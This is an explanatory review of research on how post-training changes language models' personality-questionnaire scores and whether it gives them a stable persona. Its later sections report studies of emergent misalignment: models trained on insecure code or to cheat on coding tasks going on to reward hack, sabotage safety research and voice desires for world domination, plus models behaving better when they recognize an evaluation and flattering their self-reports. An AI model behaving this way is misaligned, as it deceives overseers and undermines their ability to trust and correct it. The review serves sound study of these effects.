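# Whether post-training gives language models a persona or a way of answering questionnaires

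## How post-training changes a model's questionnaire scores

Developers build chat assistants in two stages. They first train a language model to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives and may well follow a question with another question. In the second stage, post-training, developers give the model examples of good replies to copy (supervised fine-tuning), push it toward the replies that people or other models prefer (preference training), and often reward it for completing tasks (reinforcement learning). Post-trained models are also called instruct or chat models.

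Since at least 2022, researchers have given language models personality questionnaires written for people. Post-trained models usually score as more agreeable and less neurotic than base models, and their answers are steadier. Researchers disagree about why. Training may give the model a character, teach it to describe itself well, or only teach it how to fill in a form. Choosing among these explanations first requires knowing what changes, and the measurements are less consistent than the usual summary suggests.

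### What an inventory measures

A standard personality questionnaire, or inventory, is a list of short statements called items. Most inventories used on language models score the Big Five, the traits psychologists most often use to describe how people differ: openness (curiosity and imagination), conscientiousness (order and persistence), extraversion, agreeableness (kindness and trust) and neuroticism (a tendency to worry and low mood). The Big Five Inventory, or BFI, has 44 items. Each completes the stem "I see myself as someone who...", and the respondent answers on a Likert scale, a numbered scale, here from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly).

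The item "is talkative" counts toward extraversion, so an answer of 4 is scored as a 4. The item "tends to be quiet" counts in reverse. The scorer subtracts the answer from 6, so a 2 becomes a 4. The extraversion score is the average of eight such items. Someone who strongly agreed with both statements would get a 5 and a 1, which average to a neutral 3, so the reversed items keep a tendency to agree with everything from looking like a trait.

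Researchers can get a language model's rating by letting it write an answer or by reading off the probability it assigns to each number as the next piece of text. Base models need some help with the first method, so researchers often end the prompt mid-sentence, with words like "My rating is", to make a number the natural continuation.

### Six models before and after

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) provides the main before-and-after comparison. Much of the paper concerns behavioral tasks and persona prompts, but its first part compares six base models with their post-trained versions. The models are small, with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters, and come from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families. Each one answered the BFI and the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, which covers self-control and the pursuit of goals. The researchers used three system prompts (instructions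 placed ahead of the conversation): an empty one, "You are a helpful assistant" and "Respond to instructions". They ran each prompt three times at each of three temperatures, the setting that controls how much chance enters the model's choice of words, which gave 27 outputs per item.

On average, the post-trained models scored higher on openness, agreeableness and self-regulation, and lower on neuroticism. To test these shifts, Han and colleagues used logistic regression to predict from the six trait scores whether an output came from a base model or a post-trained one. The coefficients were 1.48 for openness, −1.20 for neuroticism and 0.74 for agreeableness, while those for extraversion and conscientiousness were not significant. Agreeableness, the trait one would most expect an assistant to gain, was barely significant, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 1.44.

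These logistic regression coefficients are changes in log-odds. With the other five scores equal, an output that is one standard deviation higher in openness has about 4.4 times the odds of coming from a post-trained model (e to the power 1.48). The factor is about 2.1 for agreeableness and about 0.3 for neuroticism. Han and colleagues instead read the coefficients as distances, with post-trained models about one and a half standard deviations higher in openness, half a standard deviation higher in agreeableness, and one lower in neuroticism. But a coefficient depends on how tightly each group clusters as well as on the gap between the groups, so a small gap between two tight clusters can produce a large coefficient. The regression therefore supports the directions of these shifts but not their sizes.

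The second finding is that answers vary less after post-training. Han and colleagues used Levene's test, which checks whether groups differ in spread, and found significantly less spread for five of the six scores. The exception was again agreeableness (p = 0.54). The paper's introduction puts the fall in variability at 40.0 percent for the Big Five and 45.1 percent for self-regulation, while a figure caption puts it at 60 to 66 percent across traits. The caption's figures are for the median absolute deviation, a measure that largely ignores outliers, and the introduction doesn't specify a measure. Both may be right, though this is a guess. If the introduction used the standard deviation, a few outlying answers after post-training would keep that measure high but barely affect the median absolute deviation. The revision of 5 September 2025 still has both sets of figures, along with the standard-deviation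 reading of the coefficients. The summary of *The Personality Illusion* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning keeps the claim of greater stability but gives no percentage.

Third, the scores hang together better. In people, self-regulation tends to go with conscientiousness, openness and agreeableness, and against neuroticism. In the base models only conscientiousness and agreeableness had a reliable link with self-regulation. In the post-trained models all five traits did, and the directions mostly matched the human ones:

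| Trait | Slope on self-regulation, base models | Slope on self-regulation, post-trained models |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | not significant | 15.23 |
| Conscientiousness | 7.62 | 12.32 |
| Extraversion | not significant | 23.33 |
| Agreeableness | 6.60 | 11.36 |
| Neuroticism | not significant | −16.27 |

Han and colleagues describe the self-regulation score here as standardized, but the slopes are so large that the score seems more likely to be in raw questionnaire points. It is therefore safer to use the contrast between the two columns than the exact values.

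The researchers used different prompts for base and post-trained models, and the base version ended with the unfinished sentence "My rating is". Some of the difference between the groups could come from the wording of the prompts.

A newer comparison removes that worry. *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior* (Song, Choi and colleagues, 2025) compared four matched pairs: Qwen2.5-7B, Gemma3-4B, Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B-A3B. Both members of a pair got the same plain prompt. The researchers read the probabilities of the numbered options and averaged over two opposite orders of the scale, since the order can sway the answer. Agreeableness on the BFI rose in all four pairs, by 0.24 to 0.90 points on the five-point scale and 0.56 on average. The researchers also measured benevolence (care for people close by) and universalism (care for everyone) with the Portrait Values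 Questionnaire, which measures what a respondent cares about. Across agreeableness and these two values, scores rose in 11 of 12 comparisons. The rise in agreeableness therefore looks more reliable here than in the larger set of pairs, and it is reported in units one can interpret.

In the same experiment, post-training made answers more coherent on the values questionnaire, but not reliably on the BFI. Song and colleagues measured coherence as the share of the variation in item scores that the items' intended traits or values account for. The share would be 1 if a model gave the same answer to every item for a trait and different answers for different traits. On the values questionnaire it rose in every pair, from 0.417 to 0.613 on average. On the BFI the average went from 0.379 to 0.361, with the share rising in two pairs and falling in two. In Qwen3-30B-A3B it fell by more than half, from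 0.686 to 0.324. This doesn't contradict Han and colleagues' finding that post-training makes the profile more coherent, because they measured how whole traits relate to self-regulation, whereas Song and colleagues measured how well the items within a trait agree.

### Scenario items and the trouble with openness

All of these results rest on self-report, meaning what the model states about itself. An older benchmark, TRAIT, instead uses items that describe a situation and ask what to do. In *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2024) built its 8,000 items by expanding 71 items from the BFI and a short scale for the Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), using GPT-4 and a large database of everyday situations.

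Each TRAIT item has four options, two typical of a person high in the trait and two typical of a person low in it. In one openness item, someone at a country fair known for its arts and crafts asks how to make the most of the visit. Exploring the artists' booths or joining a craft workshop would count as high openness, and heading for the food stalls that everyone recommends or staying at the main stage would count as low. The researchers average the model's probabilities over two arrangements of the options and take the most likely option. The score is the percentage of items on which that option is a "high" one. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), a study of how pretraining data shape later behavior, still uses the benchmark on base models. It scores them by the most probable answer letter over six layouts of the question.

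Lee and colleagues made two comparisons relevant to post-training. The first was between five post-trained models, including GPT-4 and Claude, and four base models. Only two of the base models had their post-trained version in the other group, so this comparison mixes differences between model families with the effect of training. The second avoids this problem by following one base model, Llama 2 7B, through supervised fine-tuning into Tulu 2, and then through a round of preference training. The table shows both comparisons alongside the directions of change that Han and colleagues found with the BFI.

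| Trait | BFI, six pairs | TRAIT, base group → post-trained group | TRAIT, Llama 2 → Tulu 2 after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | up | 67.8 → 56.3 | −8.2 |
| Conscientiousness | no significant change | 81.7 → 91.0 | +10.4 |
| Extraversion | no significant change | 46.9 → 32.8 | −22.9 |
| Agreeableness | up | 66.7 → 78.3 | +22.9 |
| Neuroticism | down | – | −16.5 |
| Dark Triad (mean) | – | 27.0 → 9.3 | −41.0 |

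Nearly all of the change in Tulu 2's scores came with supervised fine-tuning. The preference training that followed moved no trait by more than 2.7 points. Lee and colleagues looked for the cause by using a classifier to label the training data as high or low in each trait. For seven of the eight traits, the fine-tuning data leaned in the same direction as the model's score moved. The preference data were close to balanced. These results are consistent with the model picking up the traits in its examples, but the sizes of the changes fit that explanation much less well. The data were by far the most imbalanced for openness, the trait that moved least, and only slightly imbalanced for psychopathy, which fell by almost 50 points.

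The two instruments give similar results for agreeableness and neuroticism. Their results clearly conflict for openness, which had the largest coefficient in the BFI comparison but fell in both TRAIT comparisons. The conflict is milder for extraversion, which was flat on one instrument and fell sharply on the other.

The two studies tested different models, so the questionnaires may not be the only reason their results differ. Neither paper reports giving both questionnaires to the same pairs of models before and after post-training, which would be a clean test. Song and colleagues' before-and-after figures don't help, because they cover agreeableness and the two values but not openness. The questions do suggest how the results could differ. The BFI asks whether the respondent "is curious about many different things" or "is original, comes up with new ideas", and a model trained to be useful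 would plausibly agree. TRAIT asks for advice, and a model that endorses curiosity can still send a visitor to the popular food stalls. In one extraversion example, which Lee and colleagues print in shortened form, a user walks to clear their mind and finds that inviting friends makes the walk social instead of peaceful. Suggesting solo walks is sensible advice, but it would presumably count as low extraversion on this benchmark. A scenario score may therefore partly measure how closely a model attends to what the user wants.

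An explanation of post-training's effect has to account for several changes in scores. Scores move toward traits that people approve of, most reliably agreeableness, which rises in every comparison here. Answers vary less, though how much less is uncertain. Self-regulation scores relate to Big Five scores more as they do in people, but items within a single Big Five trait don't consistently line up better. Openness seems to rise when a model rates itself and fall when it chooses advice for someone else.

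## Three explanations and what each predicts

We can't tell from a higher score alone why post-training raised it. Suppose three people fill in an inventory for an employer, and all agree with "I see myself as someone who does a thorough job". The first is conscientious and checks everything twice. The second is an applicant of average thoroughness who wants the job. The third is a clerk who fills in forms all day and ticks "agree" on every line without reading it. Their answers match, but the employer has good reason to rely only on the first person's.

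One language model behaved like the clerk. *MindShift* (2025) used the MMPI, a long clinical inventory of true-or-false statements, and Falcon-7B Instruct gave the affirmative answer 96 percent of the time. The researchers excluded the model because it failed the MMPI's built-in check for indiscriminate agreement.

### The three readings

On the character reading, post-training gives the model a stable assistant persona, meaning a set of dispositions that shape what it does across many kinds of task, and the questionnaire measures that persona. According to one version, the persona selection model, post-training picks out one of the many characters a base model can already imitate. The character reading is wrong about the model if post-trained models act no more consistently across situations than base models do, and wrong about the questionnaire if the scores depend on something other than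 those dispositions.

On the self-presentation reading, post-training teaches the model to describe itself in terms people approve of, which hides the variability of the base model. Psychologists call this socially desirable responding. Training that favored flattering self-descriptions is enough to produce it, without any intent to deceive. The reading is false if the flattering profile persists when no answer looks better than another, or when nothing marks the questions as a personality test. It is also false if the model's behavior changes as much as its self-description does.

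The format explanation holds that post-training teaches a model habits for answering a type of question, and that these habits don't reflect an underlying trait. The best-known habit is acquiescence, which means agreeing with statements regardless of their content. A model might also favor the last option in a list or the number 4. This explanation is false if reversing a statement reverses the answer and the same profile appears in ratings, multiple-choice questions and ordinary conversation.

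None of the three explanations depends on whether models have feelings. They need "personality" only in the sense used by the review *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025), which applies such words to systematic patterns in a model's output. The review calls a psychological test reliable if its results are consistent, and valid if it measures what it is meant to measure. The conscientious person, the applicant and the clerk would all give consistent answers, so steadier scores after post-training can't show which explanation is right. Higher correlations between items can't show it either, because desirability bias from training can itself raise them, according to *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025), a guide to the pitfalls of giving human tests to language models.

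### A model of a single answer

A small formula makes the differences exact. It extends one from Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, who treat an answer as the sum of a trait, a response bias and noise. Adding a term for desirability gives:

*x* = *m* + *k·t* + *r·w·d* + *f* + *e*

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
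| *x* | the answer to one item, on a scale from 1 to 5 |
| *m* | the midpoint of the scale, here 3 |
| *k* | +1 if agreeing indicates more of the trait, −1 if the item counts in reverse |
| *t* | the trait: how far the respondent's usual conduct lies above or below the midpoint, in scale points |
| *r* | how far the respondent recognizes a personality test, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully) |
| *w* | how many points the respondent would shift an answer to look good |
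| *d* | how desirable it is to agree with the item, from −1 (very undesirable) to +1 (very desirable) |
| *f* | the shift that comes from the answer format, whatever the item says |
| *e* | noise, which averages to zero over many askings |

In its pure form, each reading attributes the score to a single term: *t* for character, *r·w·d* for self-presentation and *f* for format.

The product of *w* and *d* has a precedent in research on people. In *Social desirability in personality inventories*, Bäckström and Björklund (2013) describe two equally extraverted people, Jack Enhancer and Jill Fair. Jill responds to what an item describes. Jack also responds to how good the answer would make him look, so he rates himself higher than Jill does on flattering items and the same on neutral ones. Desirable responding therefore needs both a loaded item and a respondent who wants to look good. The multiplier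 *r* adds a third condition, that the respondent notices the test. Language models could plausibly meet it because, as *From Prompts to Constructs* points out, items from the Big Five Inventory appear word for word in web text.

The formula also shows what reversed items can and can't do. Take a desirable item, with *k* and *d* both +1, and its reversed partner, with both −1. Leaving out noise, the two answers are:

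desirable item: *m* + *t* + *r·w* + *f*

reversed item: *m* − *t* − *r·w* + *f*

Half the sum of the two, minus the midpoint, is *f*, and half the difference is *t* + *r·w*. Reversed items can therefore isolate the format term, but they can't separate the trait from the wish to look good. Meyer and colleagues say the same of their own method, in which social desirability ends up in the trait estimate because it pushes answers in the same direction as a real trait would.

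They also derive a test for a whole group of respondents, which uses the correlation (ρ) between each person's average rating of the forward items and their average rating of the reversed items. If people differ mainly in the trait, those who rate the forward items high rate the reversed items low, and ρ is negative. If they differ mainly in response bias, ρ is positive. Under the formula's assumptions, bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the differences between respondents. For neuroticism in 20,993 people, ρ was −0.82, so the share was 9 percent. Because the test measures only differences between respondents, it wouldn't detect an agreeable character that every assistant shared equally. A researcher would have to look at the level of the trait estimates to find it.

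Plain acquiescence also doesn't easily explain the changes described in the previous section. On a balanced scale the reversed items cancel it out, so it can't raise agreeableness while lowering neuroticism. Explaining those shifts as an effect of the format requires assuming a more specific habit, such as a stock rating for statements about kindness that the model uses only on rating scales. Researchers could expose that habit only by changing the format, not by reversing items.

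### One item in five conditions

This example uses invented numbers and leaves out noise. The item is "does a thorough job", with *k* and *d* both +1. The conscientious person has a trait value, *t*, of 1.5 and a wish to look good, *w*, of 0. The applicant has a *t* of 0 and a *w* of 1.5. The clerk has 0 for both, but a habit of agreeing adds an *f* of 1.5. An answer such as 4.5 is an average over many askings.

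When the item appears alone, the applicant only partly suspects a personality test, so *r* is 0.6 and the applicant answers 3 + 0.6 × 1.5 = 3.9. The other two answer 4.5. In a full inventory the purpose is obvious, so *r* rises to 1 and all three answer 4.5.

The third condition is a forced choice. The respondent compares "does a thorough job" with an equally desirable statement about another trait, such as "is inventive", and says which fits better. A 5 means the thoroughness statement fits much better. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, built 30 such pairs. They had two language models rate each statement's desirability on a nine-point scale, then chose pairs whose ratings differed by at most 0.18. In their scoring model, the answer depends on the difference between the two statements' appeal to the respondent. When the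 statements are equally desirable, the effect of wanting to look good cancels out.

If the conscientious person is also slightly inventive, with a trait value of 0.5, they answer 3 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 4. The applicant wants to claim both virtues equally and answers 3. The clerk has no "agree" box to tick and falls back on another habit, such as favoring the right-hand side by one point, which gives 4 if the thoroughness statement is on the right and 2 if it is on the left.

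The fourth condition is a scenario item in which a report is due in an hour and the respondent can check the figures again or send it as it is. This looks less like a personality test, so *r* falls to 0.2 and the applicant scores 3.3. The conscientious person scores 4.5, and the clerk's score depends on the order of the options. In the last condition, someone counts the errors the respondents leave in real reports and converts the counts to the same five-point scale. There is no test to recognize and no form to fill in, so only the trait affects the score.

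| Condition (invented numbers) | Conscientious person | Applicant | Clerk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item alone | 4.5 | 3.9 | 4.5 |
| Full inventory | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Matched forced choice | 4.0 | 3.0 | 4.0, or 2.0 with sides swapped |
| Scenario item | 4.5 | 3.3 | 4.0, or 2.0 with options swapped |
| Observed behavior | 4.5 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The three respondents look identical only on the full inventory, which is the condition researchers use most often. A reversed item such as "can be somewhat careless" would identify the clerk, who would answer 4.5 while the other two answered 1.5. Identifying the applicant requires a matched choice, a disguised test or a look at the actual work.

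The forced choice also has a weakness. It shows which traits stand out, but not how high they all are. If the conscientious person were as inventive as thorough, they would answer 3, the same as the applicant. Likewise, an assistant whose training made it equally kind, careful, curious and calm would look much like one that only claims to be. Okada and colleagues gave each model 50 invented personas with varied profiles, so there were known differences to recover, but a model's default persona has no known profile to compare its answers with.

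Another way to remove the desirability term is to reword the items so that *d* is close to zero. Bäckström and Björklund had psychology students do this in a 2013 study. In *The Properties and Utility of Less Evaluative Personality Scales* (2020), they again found that neutral wording made scores less sensitive to social desirability. Neutral items keep the rating scale, so they avoid the weakness of forced choice but leave the format term in place.

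The way behavior is measured can distort the results. A model that recognizes a safety evaluation may behave better because of it, which would put *r* above zero. Many "behavioral" tasks also still have the format of a questionnaire. If a model chooses between two lotteries and the risky one is always labeled B, a preference for the letter B will look like a preference for risk.

### Where the readings blur

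Some mixture of these explanations may well be true. In *The Two-Process Theory of Machine Self-Report*, Plisiecki, Chmielewski and colleagues (2026) propose that post-training adds claims to a warm, meaningful inner life to a model's self-descriptions and suppresses claims to distress, loss of control and other states that seem unsafe for an assistant. They built a questionnaire for language models and compared 67 base models with their post-trained versions. Warm self-description rose in 62 of the 67 pairs, and the average increase across all pairs was 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. In a separate group of 41 models, the quarter that claimed the fewest unsafe states endorsed distress items at 0.19 when answering as themselves and at 0.47 when simulating a person.

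Plisiecki and colleagues take that gap as a sign of suppression, since these models can produce the content they leave out when describing themselves. The gap does resemble the applicant's behavior, but it also fits the character reading, because a calm person would rate their own distress as low and a typical person's as higher. The rise in warmth is also ambiguous, because a model can describe itself as warm without behaving warmly.

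**An eager-to-please character.** The applicant's wish to look good may be part of the applicant's character. Psychologists have argued for decades over whether socially desirable answers reflect a real trait ("substance") or a distortion to remove ("style"). One widely used desirability scale lists things that are good but untrue of most people. Crowne (1983), who co-created the scale, later wrote in *This Week's Citation Classic* that it seems to measure dependence on approval and defensiveness, which are personality traits.

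McCrae and Costa (1983), in *Social desirability scales*, tried to settle the dispute by comparing the self-ratings of 215 adults with ratings by their spouses. If desirability were only a distortion, correcting for it should have brought the two sets of ratings closer together. In most cases the correction moved them further apart, which suggested that it had removed part of the real trait.

*Social Desirability in Spouse Ratings* (Vésteinsdóttir, Steingrimsdottir and colleagues, 2019) measured desirable responding in both partners of 70 couples and found that the spouses' ratings were also susceptible to it. If both partners give flattering ratings, their agreement partly reflects that shared bias, and correcting only one partner's ratings may not bring the two closer. Something similar could happen when one assistant model grades another's behavior, since both may have learned the same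 idea of a good answer.

Other evidence suggests that substance and style are both present. In *Rethinking Trait Conceptions of Social Desirability Scales*, de Vries, Zettler and Hilbig compared students' scores on an impression-management scale with ratings by people who knew them well. The correlation was 0.45, which is hard to explain if the scale measures only distortion. In *Substance and style in socially desirable responding*, army officer trainees took desirability scales when they applied and again three years later. They scored higher as applicants, so the situation mattered, but their ranking stayed fairly stable.

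If a language model flatters users, gives way under pushback and also praises itself, a wish for approval is a fair description of its character, and the inventory has measured that trait under the wrong name. If it praises itself only when it is being assessed, the self-presentation explanation fits better.

**A character with poor self-knowledge.** A person can be reliably impatient and sincerely believe otherwise. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) tested whether models can predict their own behavior. It measured behavior on nine evaluations, including giving way to pushback and lying under pressure, and asked models how often they would do each thing in different situations. Predictions based on a description of the situation correlated with the models' behavior at only 0.04. Showing models the exact questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but predictions about "capable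 AI agents in general" based on the same information did just as well, at 0.28.

Models often behaved distinctively, but their self-descriptions did not capture it. On the evaluations of whether agents follow company policies, for example, most of the reliably measurable variation was specific to the model. Models also flattered themselves, predicting rates of harmful behavior about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. So a model's behavior can have a stable pattern of its own while its self-report mostly describes assistants in general, with some flattery added.

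If the clerk also agreed with every colleague, every customer and every proposal at meetings, we would call the clerk an agreeable person rather than describe a habit. The format reading therefore depends on the habit having limits, which is a matter of degree. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) measured the behavior of nine models on 20 dimensions in several registers, or kinds of language use. Within a register, two halves of the test produced nearly the same profile, with a correlation of 0.93. Across registers, the correlation averaged 0.76 and ranged from 0.37 to 0.97. The pattern behaves like a trait where the correlation is highest and looks more like a set of local habits where it is lowest.

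In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) had ten models rate over 100,000 words for qualities such as morality and emotional tone. They separated each model's general tendency to rate high or low from its reactions to particular words. Those reactions accounted for 16.9 percent of the variation in ratings on average, and a model's reactions on one quality helped predict its reactions on others. A format habit that ignores content can't produce this pattern. A model must respond to content to have a character, but unusual opinions about words fall well short of an assistant persona.

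### When answers and behavior disagree

The obvious test is to compare a model's self-ratings with its behavior. If agreeableness scores don't predict agreeable conduct, nobody should use them to forecast how a model will treat its users. A mismatch is weaker evidence about whether the model has a character, because a model that rates itself as impatient could still be patient in every conversation.

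Even in humans, personality inventories predict specific behaviors only weakly. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, note that correlations between people's broad traits and specific behaviors rarely exceed about 0.20, so a trait rarely accounts for more than about 4 percent of the variation in a behavior. Few people conclude from this that humans have no personalities. Questionnaires can also predict outcomes better than behavioral tasks do. *Simple questionnaires outperform behavioral tasks to measure socio-emotional skills in students* found this for school and behavioral outcomes among French pupils. One reason researchers give for such mismatches is that a questionnaire asks about typical conduct, while a task measures a single performance, often a best effort.

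A match between a model's questionnaire answers and its behavior can also mislead. Kocielnik and colleagues distinguish two possible reasons for a match. Both the answers and the behavior may come from something stable in the model, or the model may act in line with its answers because they are still in the conversation. Only the first reason supports the view that the model has a persona, so the better test is to give the questionnaire and measure the behavior in separate conversations.

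A gap between self-report and behavior therefore counts against the inventory as a measure, but it doesn't by itself refute the character reading. To refute it, researchers would need to show that the model's behavior lacks a stable pattern across situations, or that post-training did little to create one.

Two other kinds of evidence don't rely on the model's ordinary answers. The first comes from its activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. Researchers can look for a direction in these numbers that corresponds to the assistant persona, then steer the model by adding or subtracting that direction and see what changes. The second comes from jailbreaks, which are inputs or modifications that make the model act against its safety training. Some jailbreaks work by giving the model a different role to play, so a change in its answers doesn't prove that the old ones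 were a pretense. Researchers also need to check whether its conduct changes along with its answers.

| Evidence | Character reading | Self-presentation reading | Format reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire format | Similar profile in ratings, matched choices and scenario items | Profile less flattering when options match in desirability or the test is hard to recognize | Profile changes with the scale, the option order or the type of question |
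| Behavior | Conduct shifts in the same direction as the scores and is steadier across tasks than the base model's | Self-description improves much more than conduct, which stays variable | Scores predict behavior only in tasks that share the answer format |
| Activations | Steering along a persona direction changes answers and conduct together | Steering along a direction tied to approval or assessment changes self-description but not ordinary conduct | Steering along a direction tied to the answer format changes which option the model picks, whatever it says |
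| Jailbroken answers | Answers change only if conduct changes too | Answers become less flattering and more varied, even where ordinary conduct stays the same | Habits persist as long as the question format does |

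## The case for a stable assistant character

The fullest argument for the character reading is the persona selection model, which Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) of Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, set out in *The Persona Selection Model*. Applied to questionnaires, the argument has four premises:

1. Pretraining teaches a language model to simulate many characters.
2. Post-training picks out one of them, the Assistant, and refines it.
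3. The Assistant's traits largely determine how the model behaves.
4. The model's answers to an inventory report those traits.

Marks and colleagues argue for the first three. The fourth comes from anyone who reads an inventory score as a measurement of the Assistant.

The idea is older than its name. Marks and colleagues credit, among others, Jacob Andreas (2022), Murray Shanahan and colleagues (2023), and the pseudonymous writers janus (2022) and nostalgebraist (2025). They cite Andreas and janus for the first premise.

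### How training could select a character

The first premise rests on what a model needs to do to predict text. Suppose that in a story, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job he secretly wants. To continue the story well, a model has to track what each character wants and knows. A model that learns to do this for millions of texts learns to imitate a great many people.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Someone can write formally at work and casually to friends and still have one persona, as long as the persona and the situation together predict what they write.

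The second premise treats post-training as a way of updating beliefs. The version of the essay on the forum LessWrong, *the persona selection model*, spells this out. After pretraining, a model has many hypotheses about what the Assistant might be like, such as helpful, rude or manipulative. Each training example then works as evidence. For a kind of character *h*, a prompt *x* and a reply *y*, the rule amounts to:

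new weight of *h* ∝ old weight of *h* × P(*y* | *x*, *h*)

Post-training gives more weight to characters who would probably have given a training reply, and less to the others. The result is still a spread of possible Assistants, and the conversation so far affects which one appears. Marks and colleagues explicitly don't claim that there is a single, coherent persona that stays the same across contexts.

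So the theory doesn't imply a stable character unless the spread is also narrow. Steadier questionnaire answers after post-training are consistent with a narrower spread but don't prove it. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* raises a related worry that post-training may assemble the Assistant from fragments of many speakers, which could give it values that its developers never intended.

Research on activations gives some support to the first two premises. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that character-trait directions formed early in pretraining still steer the post-trained model.

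### Insecure code and broad misbehavior

The main evidence for the third premise is emergent misalignment, in which training a model to misbehave on one narrow task makes it misbehave on unrelated ones. Betley and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025 by fine-tuning post-trained models on code with security holes. In one training example, a user wants help finishing an app that collects medical and insurance details. The reply completes the code with a function whose documentation warns against using it on untrusted data, and doesn't mention the risk.

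After this training, the models also gave toxic answers to general questions unrelated to code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which builds on the experiment, notes two controls that didn't have this effect: secure code, and insecure code that the prompt presented as educational.

In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models. They asked each model the eight open-ended questions from the original study, 30 times each, and had GPT-4o rate the answers from 0 (misaligned) to 100 (aligned).

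| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

The middle column matters for the two Qwen models. Qwen3 lost 11 points from harmless code alone, so the insecurity of the code accounts for about 21 of the 32 points it lost with insecure code.

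Marks and colleagues argue that training a model on bad code can make it hostile in conversation because a person who writes such code is also more likely to be hostile. The updating rule shows how this could work. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model starts with three hypotheses about the Assistant and then trains on a reply with a security hole that nobody asked for.

| Kind of assistant (invented numbers) | Starting weight | Chance of writing the hole unasked | New weight |
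|---|---|---|---|
| Careful expert | 1,000 | 1% | 10 |
| Careless coder | 100 | 25% | 25 |
| Saboteur | 1 | 50% | 0.5 |

The saboteur's share of the total rises from 0.09 percent to 1.4 percent, about fifteenfold. If the user had asked for insecure code, all three characters would probably have written it, so the reply would not have changed their shares.

That second case is the idea behind inoculation prompting, which means asking for the bad behavior during training so that the model doesn't learn it as a general tendency. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on three datasets that cause emergent misalignment: insecure code, reward hacking (gaming the measure of success instead of doing the task), and odd but harmless tastes in art and music. When they put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" before every training example and removed it for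 testing, broad misalignment almost disappeared. The models still learned the narrow behaviors, such as writing insecure code.

The meaning of the added sentence mattered. A description of a model whose code often has subtle errors also worked, but a very similar description that didn't mention errors did not. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper with the same main title, found that inoculation reduced unwanted behavior in four settings without much loss of the intended skills. *The persona selection model*, a summary by Anthropic, reports the same effect in the company's own training. Teaching Claude to cheat on coding tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination, but explicitly asking for the cheating prevented this.

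Inoculation fits the persona selection model well, but it can also be explained without a character. Tan and colleagues also trained a model on math answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. When the training prompts included "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, often still in capitals. Their explanation, which applies equally well to malice, is that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less.

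The inoculation is also incomplete. A short system prompt about writing code can bring the broad misbehavior back, even though the model never saw that prompt in training. The paper quotes this prompt once as "You write insecure code" and once as "You write secure code". If the second wording is right, the result is especially strange, because an instruction to write secure code should make the model less likely to act like a saboteur.

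### Why a questionnaire habit would not do this

If fine-tuning taught only habits for a type of task, training on code would change how a model writes code but not how it answers open questions about other subjects. Inoculation is also hard to explain this way, since the training replies are the same with and without the added sentence.

These experiments take a finished assistant and change its behavior by training it on unusual data. They show that the effects of training can spread through something like a character, which makes it plausible that ordinary post-training works the same way. But they don't show that ordinary post-training raised agreeableness scores in this way.

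Behavior can also carry over from stories to chats, an even wider jump between formats. In *Story Imprinting* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 6,000 short stories about people giving and receiving advice. In 100 of them, a helpful adviser slips in harmful advice after an insult. The fine-tuned model gave harmful advice in 16 percent of chats where the user turned rude and in none where the user stayed polite. After training on harmless stories alone, the rate with rude users was 0.9 percent. In related experiments, the model picked up quirks more often from helpful characters than from dismissive ones, as if it learned more from characters who resembled the Assistant.

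This result counts against the format reading, but it is also hard to explain with the persona selection model. The paper suggests a possible conflict because the stories contain only humans and no AI characters. The updating rule adds to the problem. Any helpful assistant would write a story on request, as the model did during training, so the story should have been no more evidence about the Assistant than a crime novel is about its author.

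In one experiment, Marks and colleagues directly compared a base model with its post-trained version. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message about a coin flip, in which heads meant working out a dice probability and tails meant writing a script for poisoning a city's water supply. When the model continued the user's text, it wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across 50 variants, it favored whichever result led to the task it normally prefers, while the base model mostly stayed near 50 percent.

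Nobody had asked the model to describe itself, so a habit of flattering self-description doesn't explain the result. A general aversion to harmful text might explain it, at least where the disliked task was as harmful as this one.

The format of the training data still makes a large difference to how far misbehavior spreads. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of training data but kept its content, for example by turning bad medical advice into code, or insecure code into advice. This reduced misalignment by 52.5 percent on average. They also measured how close each test question was to the training data, using the model's activations from before the harmful training. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, answers tended to be less harmful when the question was further from the training data, with an average rank correlation of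 −0.73.

Li and colleagues conclude that the training doesn't install a general evil persona. For comparison, they used a system prompt to tell models to be evil. The correlation between distance and harm then averaged only −0.08, but it was −0.66 in one model and +0.69 in another.

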